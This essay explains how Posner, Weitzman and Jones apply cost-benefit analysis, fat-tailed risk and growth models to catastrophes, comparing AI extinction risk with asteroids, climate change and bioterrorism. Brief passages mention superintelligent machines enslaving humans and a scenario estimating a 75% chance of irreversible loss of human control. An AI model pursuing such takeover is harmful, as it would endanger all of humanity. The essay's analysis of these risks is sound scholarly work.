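# How Posner, Weitzman and Jones weigh AI existential risk against other catastrophes

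## How economists price a catastrophe, and how Posner did it in 2004

The economics of catastrophe deals with disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, or all of it, and whose probability is low or unknown. It covers asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have limited money and attention for such dangers, so they have to decide how much to devote to AI and how much to asteroids, pandemics or climate change.

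Three American scholars have applied standard economic tools to catastrophic risks. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, analysed four catastrophes in 2004 and mentioned AI but left it out of his calculations. Martin Weitzman, an environmental economist at Harvard, argued in 2009 that climate change was more worrying than "runaway computer systems". Since 2023, Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, has modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring.

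Posner, Weitzman and Jones do not all mean the same thing by a catastrophe. Posner's definition, which Weitzman later quoted, covers any very unlikely event whose harm would be great and sudden enough to seem "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". Posner applied it both to a permanent 20% fall in national income and to the death of everyone. Existential risk is a narrower idea, meaning the probability of human extinction or of some equally final loss.

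### The tools

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Posner (2006) uses the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami as an example in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. If a wave like that comes once a century and kills 250,000 people, the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a measure with the harm it should prevent. A warning system would probably be worth its cost. Moving everybody away from the coast usually would not be, because one has to weigh the yearly cost of relocation against 2,500 deaths, not 250,000.

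To compare deaths with dollars, economists use the value of a statistical life, which Posner explains in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If a person will pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the value is $70 divided by 0.00001, or $7 million. This is the total that 100,000 such people would pay to prevent, on average, one death among them, not a sum for which any of them would agree to die. US policymakers now use about $10 million. The figure rises with income, so an American number does not apply to poor countries. Most of the studies behind it cover risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and Posner's calculations depend on whether it holds for much smaller risks.

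Economists discount future harms, so at a yearly rate r, a harm H in t years counts today as H/(1 + r)^t. A loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as about $370 billion at 1%, and about $20 billion at 4%. A loss of $1 every year forever counts as $1/r in total, which is $100 at 1% and $25 at 4%. Posner's chapter therefore treats discounting at 4% as equivalent to caring fully about the next 25 years and not at all about anything later, and discounting at 1% as doing the same with a horizon of 100 years. Posner leaned toward the lower rate and thought that even 1% might be too high, since most people care at least a little whether civilisation survives in later centuries.

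The last tool is risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). It measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The usual formula for the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consumption c is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes u(c) = ln c when γ = 1 and u(c) = −1/c when γ = 2.

Suppose someone who lives on $50,000 a year can swap it for a coin flip between $25,000 and $100,000. The flip averages $62,500. With γ = 1, the person is indifferent, because halving consumption lowers utility by as much as doubling it raises utility. With γ = 2, the flip is worth only as much as a certain $40,000, so the person should refuse. Utility at γ = 2 is −1/c, which can never rise above zero, so even infinite wealth would add no more utility for this person than a drop to $25,000 would take away. But the formula only ranks levels of consumption for people who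 are alive. Weighing wealth against extinction requires another term for the value of being alive, which Jones later added.

### The inverse test

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner starts from a long list of disasters and drops most of them, dismissing earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as too small to count. He keeps four: asteroid impacts, an accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Only asteroid impacts have a good enough record of past events to estimate probabilities from. The closest examination of the book's arithmetic is *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review essay in an economics journal.

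For the other catastrophes, Posner worked backward from spending to probability. Expected loss is C = P × L, where P is the probability and L the loss. Since P was unknown, he used the government's annual spending against the disaster as C and calculated P = C/L. A government that spends $1 billion a year against a $100 billion disaster is acting as though the disaster had a 1% annual chance of happening. Posner called this inverse cost-benefit analysis and compared it to working out a probability from an insurance premium. If independent estimates of P are far above the implied figure, society may be spending too little.

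The asteroid sum runs as follows. A ten-kilometre asteroid would kill everyone, which in 2004 meant about 6 billion people. Posner doubled the number to account for future lives that nobody would get to live, and priced each life at $50,000:

12 billion × $50,000 = $600 trillion

$4 million of yearly spending ÷ $600 trillion ≈ 1 in 150 million

Parson rounds the result to 1 in 100 million. Asteroids of that size strike every 50 to 100 million years, so by this calculation the budget was roughly right.

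It looks very different for a two-kilometre asteroid, which would kill perhaps 1.5 billion people. Here Posner priced each life at $2 million, for a loss of $3 quadrillion ($3,000 trillion). The same $4 million then implies a probability of about 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000, three thousand times higher. (An account of a talk that Posner gave in 2005, Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, has the astronomers' estimate for this strike as 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million. Those are the odds for the ten-kilometre asteroid, so somebody probably mixed up the two. Even they would leave a gap of about eight to fifteen times.)

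The price of killing a quarter of humanity comes out five times higher than the price of killing all of it because the calculations use two different values of life. Parson discussed this discrepancy at length.

The table gives all the sums. Parson reports or infers the outside estimates, except the one for the accelerator, which is Posner's own guess.

| Catastrophe | Loss assumed | Yearly spending | Implied yearly probability | Outside estimate, per year |
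|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-kilometre asteroid | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Two-kilometre asteroid | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | about 1 in 250,000 |
| Accelerator accident | $600 trillion | none, or at most about $1 million | zero, or 1 in 600 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Abrupt climate change (US losses only) | $67 trillion | $1.7 billion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 |
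| Bioterrorist attack (US deaths only) | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |

The climate row contains a correction. Posner assumed a permanent 20% cut in US output, a loss of $2 trillion a year, and divided it by a 3% discount rate to get $67 trillion. The book gives the implied probability as 1 in 388,000, and Posner repeated that number in the 2005 talk. Parson points out that it is ten times too low, which made the climate budget look ten times less adequate than it was. Parson also added about $3 billion of spending on energy technology that Posner had left out, and moved the disaster a few decades into the future. That brings the implied probability to around 1 in 10,000 a year, inside the range of expert guesses, and removes most of the case for higher spending.

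The accelerator case differs from the others because the danger comes from something people want to build. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began operating on Long Island in 2000, had a very slight theoretical chance of producing a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all the matter around it until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across. Posner put the yearly chance at 1 in 10 million. With a loss of $600 trillion, that gives an expected cost of $60 million a year. The collider cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and Posner guessed its benefits at $250 million a year. Parson calculates that over ten years, at a 3% discount rate, the project comes out about $400 million ahead if one ignores the strangelet risk and about $100 million behind if one includes it.

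The result depends entirely on the guesses. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 500 million, which a team at the European laboratory CERN gave as an upper bound, the expected cost of the danger is $10 million in total and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, reports that Posner admitted the figures were "arbitrary". Still, this is the only place in the book where Posner weighs a technology's benefits against the chance that it kills everyone, the trade-off Jones later studied for AI.

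### Superintelligent machines

In a passage from the book that Rosen quotes, Posner writes that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", and might use mind control to make revolt impossible, as in the film *The Matrix*. But the book has no loss figure, spending figure or implied probability for them. According to Parson, this is because Posner thought that superintelligent machines, like omnivorous nanomachines, would need decades of scientific advance before they became a real threat. This is consistent with the opening of the book's fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, where Posner takes modest comfort from the thought that total risk will be greater several decades on than today, which leaves time to prepare for the worst dangers, though "we must begin".

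In *Catastrophe*, a blog review of the book, Peter (2005) was disappointed at how little attention AI got. Peter guessed that another reason was that AI is mostly an engineering problem, where expertise in law and economics would not help much.

The timing argument is weaker than it looks, at least on Posner's own terms. The lack of a probability cannot have been the obstacle, since Posner devised the inverse test for risks whose probability is unknown and used it on one of them, bioterrorism. Discounting does not make the loss negligible either. A $600 trillion loss thirty years off, discounted at 3%, is still almost $250 trillion, well above the figure Posner used for abrupt climate change. In 2004, though, there was little a government could buy with an AI safety budget, and perhaps that was enough to leave the subject out of a book about policy. Posner did not rule the danger out. Bostrom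 (2009), in a survey of estimates of the risk of human extinction, notes that Posner gave no number for the total risk but called it "significant".

Posner was sceptical about how much humanity might gain from very advanced technology. His book proposes what Parson describes as a modest version of the precautionary principle. Posner argues that happiness tracks wealth only weakly, and that people who are already rich spend more and more on goods meant to outdo their neighbours. Growth beyond the level of today's rich countries therefore adds little to welfare and is unlikely to make up for any extra risk of catastrophe that comes with it. In the utility formula, this amounts to a belief that γ is high, though Posner never wrote it that way. Parson complains that it is hard to tell where in the book Posner applies the principle.

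The economist David Friedman had suggested that scientific progress might turn people into more or less immortal "near-gods". Posner calls this "rather a dubious plus" and says the benefit would be smaller than the harm of extinction, in a passage from his book reproduced on Stafforini's quotation page *Richard Posner*. He adds that the change might even count as a kind of extinction, since we say that the early hominids died out, not that they became us.

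### Parson's objections

Some reviewers rejected the idea of pricing a catastrophe at all. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006) called the $600 trillion price on humanity an "unintentional reductio ad absurdum" of Posner's school of economics. Parson's criticism was more patient and more damaging, because Parson accepts cost-benefit analysis but argues that Posner did it badly.

One problem with the inverse test is that it compares totals, while the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar achieves. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right budget is zero, however large the loss would be. Suppose that spending E lowers the probability according to P(E) = kE^(−a), where a is the percentage by which P falls when spending rises by 1%. Society wants to minimize the sum of spending and expected loss, E + P(E) × L. At the minimum, the last dollar spent reduces expected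 loss by exactly one dollar, which gives E/L = a × P. Posner's ratio therefore equals the true probability only when a is 1. If precautions work poorly and a is 0.1, the ratio will be a tenth of the true probability even when the budget is optimal.

Posner knew this. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, he calls the test's result "just a clue" and gives an example in which a first $1 billion cuts an expected loss from $10 billion to $500 million, so a second billion would be wasted. Parson accepts that the test may work for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart. The formula shows how far apart they need to be. For the two-kilometre asteroid budget to have been right, *a* would have to be about 1/3,000, which means doubling the budget would have cut the risk by about a fiftieth of one per cent. That is hard to believe, because the programme could give years of warning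 of an object that Posner thought engineers could probably deflect. The corrected climate figures are close together, so the test is inconclusive for climate change.

Bioterrorism falls somewhere in between. The gap is a factor of 50 to 5,000, but it depends on Parson's guess at the probability and on what counts as spending. *Reason* objected that Posner had left out intelligence work, military operations and ordinary biotechnology, and guessed that including them would put the implied probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If they are included, the gap could disappear.

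The value of life is a separate matter. Posner cut it a hundredfold whenever the yearly probability of death fell below one in a million, which is where the $50,000 comes from. Parson finds none of the three arguments for this persuasive:

- Studies of how people trade money for safety do not cover risks that small. True, but at $5 million a life the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, so one would hardly expect to find such studies, and their absence is no evidence for a lower value.
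- People tend to ignore tiny risks. They also exaggerate them when the danger is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded.
- The value of life changes when the risk of death is large, so it might also change when the risk is very small. But standard utility theory explains the first effect and gives a constant value for every risk below about 1 in 1,000.

With a conventional value per life, the $600 trillion becomes $24 to $60 quadrillion, 40 to 100 times as much. Posner described $600 trillion as an extremely conservative estimate, and raising it strengthens the book's conclusion about asteroids. The difference matters more for AI, because under Posner's own rule the lower value per life applies only to risks below one in a million a year. The $600 trillion figure is therefore wrong for anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction through AI above that.

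Parson's remaining complaint is that the method gives no guidance on what to do. This hardly matters for asteroids, since the answer is to find them with telescopes and deflect them. But for climate change, Posner recommends an emissions tax without estimating its cost, and for bioterrorism, the serious options are limits on research and civil liberties, which Posner does not try to price. Parson thinks cost-benefit analysis can handle asteroids and climate change. But Parson sees decisions about dangerous research and terrorism as choices about what kind of society people want, and thinks adding up what each person would pay is a poor way to make them. AI seems to belong at least partly with dangerous research and terrorism, though neither Posner nor Parson discusses where to put it.

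Parson still accepts the book's broad case that these dangers are real, that they get less attention than they deserve and that governments should do more about them. The asteroid result holds up best. But the test favored more spending on nearly everything Posner applied it to, and it gave no way to tell which of the four risks should get the next dollar. Evaluating the risks one at a time may also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, because even if a policy against each one passes its own cost-benefit test, society should not necessarily pay for them all.

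## Weitzman in 2009: why climate change ranked above "runaway computer systems"

Posner used the inverse test when a probability was unknown. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, adopted Posner's definition of a catastrophe and asked what standard economics recommends when nobody can know the probability. He was concerned with a collapse in the welfare of the whole planet, up to the end of civilisation or of life. He concluded that ignorance itself increases the expected harm from such a danger, in theory without limit. Since this could hold for any danger with no obvious limit on the harm, Weitzman had to explain why he worried more about climate change than about asteroids, pandemics or "runaway computer systems".

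### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Set consumption today at 1, and let C be future consumption after subtracting any damage from climate change. How much would people give up now for one extra, certain unit of consumption in the future? With risk aversion γ, the answer is

β × E[C^(−γ)],

where β is the discount on the future and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. At γ = 2 an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level. The average therefore depends heavily on how likely the very bad outcomes are.

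Economists usually assume that the growth of consumption, ln C, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, which measures the spread. The value of the extra unit is then finite:

β × exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²).

But nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and from prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman represents by a number k. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has fat tails, meaning that the probability of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Under a normal distribution, as Conte and Kelly (2021) point out, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a 0.13% chance. For six standard deviations, the chance is about one in a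 billion. If the spread is estimated from only five observations, the corresponding chances are about 2% and 0.2%.

Far out in the tail, the probability of a given fall in ln C shrinks like a power law with exponent n + k, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. If n + k is 10, a fall of 20 in ln C is about 1,000 times (2^10) less likely than a fall of 10, but it makes an extra unit about 485 million times (e^20, at γ = 2) more valuable than the smaller fall does. More data raises n, so the growth in value outweighs the shrinking probability only at larger falls, but it always does eventually. The average value of an extra unit is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. It still holds if the bell curve or the utility formula is changed, provided that people stay risk averse however poor they get.

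The infinity comes from outcomes in which people consume too little to survive. If ln C fell by 10, for example, they would consume 1/22,000 of what they do today.

### The cap

Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, below which everyone dies. To choose it he used a parameter, λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life and measured in multiples of yearly consumption. If λ is 100, people would give up 0.01% of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) and utility becomes

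u(C) = 1 + λ − 1/C, with death counting as zero.

The constant 1 + λ stands for the value of being alive. Weitzman noted that Robert Hall and Charles Jones had used essentially the same function two years earlier, in a paper on health spending.

In his numerical example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Utility today is 1,001 − 1 = 1,000, so doing nothing gives an expected utility of 0.995 × 1,000 = 995. Giving up a share w of consumption to remove the danger completely gives a utility of 1,001 − 1/(1 − w). The two are equal when 1/(1 − w) = 6, or w = 5/6, so society would give up as much as 83% of its consumption. That figure is a maximum, not a recommended budget.

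The result depends on λ. Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and thought the figure for civilisation must be much higher, but 1,000 was only an illustration. Avoiding the same risk is worth 33% of consumption at λ = 100 and 98% at λ = 10,000. Posner, by contrast, had cut the value of a life a hundredfold for very small risks. This dependence was Weitzman's main point, since a cap removes the infinity but leaves the answer dependent on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. Nothing in the calculation is specific to the climate, so a 0.5% chance of extinction through AI would justify the same 83%.

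### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He granted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the criticism in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

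One of his objections was to the unlimited value that the uncapped formula puts on consumption near zero. If deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, the formula implies that society should pay even when the chance of impact is 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. Weitzman's cap already deals with this, so the objection applies more strongly to the theorem than to the worked example.

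Nordhaus also pointed out that the expected value is infinite only if the tail is very fat or γ is very high. To measure the tail of real economic disasters, he looked at changes in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than 50% in about 1% of the observations. He calculated that a tail of that shape would make the expected value infinite only if γ were at least 4, and Weitzman used 2. I would not put much weight on this test for extinction, because no slump in the record hit every country at once, and Weitzman's main argument was that we cannot learn the shape of the far tail from a finite record.

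The more practical objection, much like Parson's to the inverse test, is that Weitzman's theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy can stop the very worst asteroids, they don't affect the choice of policy.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, defended the idea more than the mathematics. He argued that a policymaker who considers a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally likely should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because being wrong about it would do far more harm. Similarly, a homeowner should not flip a coin when two equally credible advisers disagree about fire insurance. He also doubted that the world could wait for clear signs of disaster and then change course, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later, and about 20% after a thousand years.

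Neither of them won the debate outright. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that there is "no universal rule" for when cost-benefit analysis applies. One can reject the infinite expected loss and still believe that unlikely outcomes matter a great deal. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5% or less.

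### The climate numbers

Weitzman estimated a 5% chance that the world will warm by more than 10°C over about two centuries, and a 1% chance that it will warm by more than 20°C, if efforts to cut emissions are only gradual. He based both figures on estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He pooled 22 studies cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and read them as giving a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C.

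He then allowed for the carbon that warming releases from permafrost and wetlands. In the standard formula, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the combined strength of the feedbacks, and the released carbon adds about 0.067 to g. This raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these results down and described them as "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

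Nordhaus thought the pooling was wrong because averaging the 95th percentiles of separate studies does not give the 95th percentile of the combined evidence. Small, noisy studies raise the average. Weitzman conceded that his 5% might be 2%, but said his argument would hold anyway. Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that sensitivity cannot be much above 12°C. That would rule out an infinite loss from temperature alone, but 12°C is within the range that Weitzman thought would "effectively destroy planet Earth as we know it".

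Later evidence has lowered the estimated chance of a very high climate sensitivity. In *Climate Shock* (2015), Weitzman and the economist Gernot Wagner fitted a log-normal curve to the range in the IPCC's 2013 report and got a 3.1% chance of a sensitivity above 6°C. The same curve gives about 1.3% for a sensitivity above 7°C and 0.13% for one above 10°C, roughly a quarter and an eighth of the 2009 figures. Weitzman had called log-normal curves fat-tailed in 2009, but the book places them between thin and fat. The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and the very likely range to 2–5°C. These ranges leave out the permafrost carbon that Weitzman had added.

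Extreme warming would also not necessarily cause extinction. Economic models commonly assume that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + aT²) of what it would have been. If 3°C reduces consumption by 3%, this formula implies that 20°C reduces it by 58%. Weitzman preferred exp(−aT²), which implies a 74% reduction. Both losses are far below the 99.9% at which everyone dies in his example. He would have answered that nobody knows the right formula for such temperatures. That is true, but it means he assumed the 0.5% chance of extinction rather than deriving it from the climate figures.

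### The ranking

Weitzman listed the "nightmare scenarios" that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He did not feel that any was nearly as critical, but admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He then defended this judgment for two of the scenarios.

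Weitzman's example of a biotechnology risk was that genetically modified crops might spread into the wild and wreck ecosystems. He argued that nature has tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years and kept only the fittest, so a plant designed for traits that people like is unlikely to outcompete wild ones. This may well be right about crops, but it doesn't apply to engineered pathogens, the biological danger that Posner had analysed.

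Astronomers know something about the orbits of asteroids and the frequency of past collisions. Weitzman compared his 1% chance of warming above 20°C with the chance of a once-in-100-million-years asteroid impact. The chance of such an impact over two centuries is 200 in 100 million, or 0.0002%, so the warming is 5,000 times as likely. Weitzman wrote "roughly 10,000", but a factor of two hardly matters here. If the chance of the warming were 0.13% instead of 1%, the ratio would still be about 650.

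Both comparisons depend on the sum n + k from the theorem. The genetic argument is prior knowledge, which makes k high, and the collision record is observation, which makes n high. A high value of either limits how far the bad tail can extend. Both are low for the climate, because nobody has observed a planet respond to so much greenhouse gas so quickly.

Weitzman did not apply this criterion to runaway computer systems, and it is hard to see how they would meet it. There was no record of past cases to supply n, and he named no principle, like natural selection for crops, that might supply k. By his own measure, AI looks at least as open-ended as the climate. He instead set climate change apart because it had a "smoking gun", published studies from which one could work out a probability. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where he argues that a probability deserves more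 weight, other things being equal, when it is vague.

The value of n + k also cannot determine a ranking by itself, because it measures ignorance about the tail rather than the chance of disaster. If the loss is capped, a well-understood danger can be worse than a poorly understood one. In Weitzman's example, avoiding a 2% chance of extinction that everyone agreed on would be worth 95% of consumption, compared with 83% for avoiding a poorly understood 0.5% chance.

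Nordhaus thought the number of catastrophes the theorem could apply to counted against it. If we accepted it, he wrote, we would probably "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". Weitzman called this guilt by association. He repeated the list, including runaway computer systems, and replied that each of the other dangers might deserve its own rough estimate, but that this was no reason to ignore climate change. That was a fair reply, but it didn't compare the dangers. In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement" as one of the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to tail events, but doesn't discuss it further.

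### Robots in 2015

Weitzman returned to the comparison in *Climate Shock*. An excerpt from the book, *How does climate stack up against other worst-case scenarios?* (2015), replaces runaway computer systems with "robots" and gives at least a sentence of argument about most of the dangers.

| Danger | Argument in 2009 | Argument in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Past impacts point to a tiny probability | $2 to $3 billion and ten years of work would pay for a test of deflection |
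| Biotechnology | Natural selection limits modified crops | The same |
| Strangelets | None | Upper bounds on the probability run from 0.0000002% to 0.002% |
| Runaway computers or robots | None | A takeover has never happened, and its probability is "very, very small" |
| Nuclear weapons | None | The US already spends hundreds of billions a year on security |
| Pandemics | None | The extra effort needed is a small share of national income |
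| Nanotechnology | None | None |

Wagner and Weitzman still put climate change first. They estimated a roughly 10% chance of eventual warming above 6°C, which the book's notes link to greenhouse gases reaching two and a half times their pre-industrial level. They thought current efforts on climate change fell much further short of what was needed than efforts on the other dangers, although they conceded they were "no experts" on those. They also pointed out that the Earth has been through something similar, since carbon dioxide was last this high more than three million years ago, when the sea was up to 20 metres higher.

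In 2009 Weitzman had stressed the opposite, that climate change was so dangerous because its speed and scale were unprecedented. The two claims can be reconciled, since carbon dioxide has been this high before but may never have risen this fast. But a lack of precedent can't be a reason to worry more about the climate and less about robots. Nuclear powers had never fought an all-out war with each other either, and Wagner and Weitzman did not dismiss nuclear weapons for that reason.

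In 2009, Weitzman also objected to economists who treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He and Wagner later came close to doing this. They gave no figure for robots and wrote that the chance of a strangelet "might as well be" zero, although the highest bound they quote for it is ten times the two-century asteroid risk.

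## Jones in 2023 and 2024: how much extinction risk is AI-driven growth worth?

AI might kill everyone, but it might also make everyone much richer, so society has to decide whether to accept the risk at all, as well as how much to spend on reducing it. Nobody gains from an asteroid strike, so the economic question there is how much to spend on preventing one. Posner faced a choice like the one about AI with the particle accelerator, but its benefits were small. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers a technology that might multiply incomes many times over. Jones suspected that the benefits and the danger go together, since an AI able to transform the economy is the kind most likely to threaten humanity. The paper, which Jones later revised for a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), has two models, and in both the catastrophe is the death of every human being.

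### How long to use AI

In the first model, AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g, and each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society chooses T once. To keep things simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately and that consumption never changes afterwards. Being dead counts as zero, so expected welfare is proportional to

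e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). Society should keep going until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a value of a statistical life of $10 million and spreads it over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left. Dividing the resulting $250,000 a year by average US consumption of $40,000 gives a v of about 6 today. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the rule because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

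With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ. Jones uses the standard utility formula plus a constant for the value of being alive, which he sets so that v starts at 6. If today's consumption is 1, the results are:

- With γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. To reach 10, ln c has to rise to 4, which means 55 times today's consumption and 40 years of AI. The total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
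- With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. Consumption only has to rise by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.
- With γ = 3, the figures are 27%, 2.4 years and 2%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not use AI at all, whatever γ is. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up". How much this matters depends on γ. With γ = 1, cutting the yearly risk to 0.5% would raise the total risk of extinction to 50%, because society would extend its use of AI to 140 years. With γ = 2, the total risk that society should accept never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk is. The 4% result therefore depends much less on the made-up yearly risk than the famous one-in-three result does.

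People also differ in how much risk they should accept. With γ = 2, someone who lives on half the US average has a v of 2.5 and should accept AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who lives on twice the average has a v of 13 and should refuse it above about 0.8%. But extinction would kill both, so they can't each choose their own level of risk. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

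### Growth without AI, and the option to pause

In the first model, AI is the only source of growth, so the economy never grows again once society switches AI off. Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, let consumption grow by 2% a year whenever AI is off. With γ just above 1, the optimal length of AI use fell from 37 years to 15, and with γ = 2 or 3, AI was no longer worth using.

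With γ = 2 and a 4% discount rate, a first year of growth at 10% instead of 2% adds about 1.33 to the present value of utility, which is less than the 1.58 or so lost to a 1% chance of extinction. If the alternative to AI is no growth at all, the gain is 2.5 and the loss is 1.5, so the risk is worth taking. Jones's figure of 4.5 years at γ = 2 therefore comes from comparing AI with permanent stagnation, which almost no one proposes.

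Houlden also considered pausing before using AI. In one version, AI would bring 30% growth, and a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. The gain in those cases was as much as 3.27% of the value of the future, and the loss in the others was around 0.4%.

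In another version, society could choose the length of the pause, and the yearly risk fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden first reported that pausing was worthwhile only if risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he found that an error had made the code settle on local optima instead of the best overall choice. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in more cases than he first reported.

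How fast a pause lowers the risk matters at least as much, and Houlden assumed the speed. At his rates, halving the risk takes between 3.5 and 7 years. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario where this takes 2.9 months if an AI company devotes all its computing power to safety research. In that scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. Doing the safety research first could cut this to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan based the scenario on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Because these estimates range from three months to seven years, the models can't settle whether to pause.

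### The risk cutoff

In his second model, Jones allows for growth without AI. Society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI. Adoption carries a one-time probability δ that everyone dies. If people survive, their consumption grows faster forever, and they may also live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

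If U is the total discounted utility of everyone who will ever live, society should adopt AI when (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The highest acceptable risk, or risk cutoff, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

For γ = 2, U is proportional to 7/r − 1/(r + g), where r is the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets r at 2%. The sums are then short:

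- Without AI, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With 10% growth, U = 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, so the cutoff is 4.9%.
- With infinite consumption from the first day, which economists call a singularity, U = 7/0.02 = 350, and the cutoff is 7.1%.
- With 10% growth and half the mortality, r falls to 1.5% and U rises to 458, so the cutoff is 29%.

The 2023 paper gives these cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
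|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds so little at γ = 2 because utility has a ceiling. On this scale the ceiling is 7, and a year of life today is worth 6. Ordinary growth would also bring people close to 7 eventually, so AI only gets them there sooner. This is a more precise form of Posner's doubts about further wealth.

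With γ at 1 or below there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ, but the evidence Lashkari (2025) discusses in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* may support a lower one. Studies suggest that the value of a statistical life rises by 5% to 10% when income rises by 10%. In Jones's framework, that implies a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8, whereas a γ of 2 would imply a rise of about 22%.

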